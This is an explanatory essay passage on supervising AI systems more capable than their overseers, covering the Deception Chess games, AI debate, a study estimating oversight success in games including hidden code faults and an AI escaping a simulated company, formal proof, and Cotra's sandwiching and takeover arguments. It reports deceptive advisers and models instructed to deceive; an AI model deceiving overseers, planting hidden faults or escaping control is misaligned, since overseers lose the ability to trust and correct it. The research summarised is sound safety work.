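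Raters' approval mostly matches accuracy on questions they can judge, and training on approval makes models more accurate on those questions. Approval and accuracy diverge on questions that are too hard for the raters, which are the ones where an expert most needs a stronger system. Rewarding verified answers instead of approved ones avoids the raters' mistakes, but it only works for tasks where answers can be checked reliably.

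### Deception chess

*Deception Chess* describes a game in which a small group of chess players tested whether a person could make use of advisers who are more capable but may be lying. A weak player, rated very roughly 800 to 900, faced a chess program with help from three advisers rated 1500 to 1600, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. Everyone could discuss each move, and the game took about two and a half hours.

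The player won but misjudged the advisers, giving a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest one. That liar had offered good advice early on to gain trust and planned to betray the player later, but the program played so badly that the liar never had an opportunity.

On move 21 the honest adviser recommended an active queen move. The liar also thought the move was best, so he falsely warned that the queen would get trapped. The player believed the warning and chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the liar had accidentally saved the game. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, and the player refused because the idea looked suspicious.

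The player judged the moves rather than the people. This worked because the player could recognise many good moves without being able to find them, and could avoid positions that looked risky.

A second game went worse. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900. With time running out, the player captured a rook on a liar's advice, while the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. The player lost the queen and was checkmated 12 moves later. The advisers had found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so the honest one often had only general principles to offer, which the liars could offer just as easily.

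The organiser ran only these two games. The second player also misread chess notation and thought there was only one liar, so the larger skill gap may not have caused the loss. The advisers were human amateurs, and nobody knows how much better a superhuman liar would do.

### Debate and the capability gap

In the second game, the honest adviser had to show the truth to someone who couldn't work it out. Debate is a more organised attempt at this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them, in the hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. Engels and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, which found that interacting with a stronger model can improve a judge's accuracy.

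Engels and colleagues tested how the capabilities of debaters and judges affect the outcome of debates between language models. Two models argued over three rounds, and a third read the transcript and chose a winner without seeing any source text behind the question. On three of four question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were barely better at misleading them. On the fourth, capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

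They also studied three other games between an overseer and an opponent. They measured general capability with ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. As in chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger side can expect about ten wins for every loss. From the results, they estimated how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer has to | Estimated success |
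|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify and vote out a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but that is barely better than no oversight, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success in all four games generally falls further as the gap grows.

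These estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps are easier to oversee, but every step has to work. If three independent steps each succeeded 80% of the time, all three would succeed only 51% of the time.

The percentages come from lines fitted to games between individual models, and the researchers didn't run the whole chain. They told the models to deceive, which may produce different behaviour from deception learned in training. The overseers were all language models, so the results don't directly show how well a human expert would do. Some details are more encouraging than the totals. More capable models hid working faults more often, but mainly because more of their faults worked, and the working faults were no harder to spot.

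### How much the narrow cases can teach

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) thinks that formal proof can spread far beyond mathematics, with programs checking the answers and people checking the questions. Software is the most promising area. Amazon already uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what. Miranda sees no reason in principle why even love couldn't be formalised.

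Miranda accepts that translating a question into formal language is hard. The translation can also leave people a lot to check, as Axiom's classification of finite simple groups did. Advice poses a further problem, because a proof only establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. "This plan will make a profit" might follow from ten assumptions about customers and competitors, and Lean can't check whether any of them are true.

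Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested in 2021 that people should practise on models already better than some humans at a particular task. GPT-3, for example, had probably learned enough from medical text to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate the kind of advice those strangers gave.

One version of the proposal, "sandwiching", uses a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get the best out of the model without the other group's help, and the more capable group then judges the result. For instance, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, and software engineers would then assess the code. Researchers can thus measure whether a method of supervision works, which they couldn't do if nobody knew the right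 answer. But a method that works when the model could fool only the first group may fail when it could fool both.

Cotra thought some narrow systems were more useful than others as practice for supervising general-purpose AI. AlphaGo Zero makes moves that top players may not recognise as good, but winning and losing provide an exact training signal. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice and summarising, for which developers have to rely on human judgment. By that standard, chess and Go are poor practice for supervising a chatbot, and medicine is a closer match.

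Cotra later became more worried about relying on human judgment in training. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she argues that using human feedback to train a powerful model on many different tasks would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions.

A stronger objection to learning from narrow systems is that their goals were fixed. Someone who has used Stockfish for years has learned to deal with a system that makes mistakes but was not trained to seem right to its users. That experience could mislead them when they use a model whose training did reward seeming right, because a reliable model and a merely persuasive one would both produce a long run of answers that looked good.

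The objection holds for track records that depend on users' impressions, but it is much weaker where the check doesn't depend on those impressions, as with Lean proofs and hurricane forecasts. Even a system with no incentive to mislead can have a serious flaw that its users miss for years, as KataGo did.
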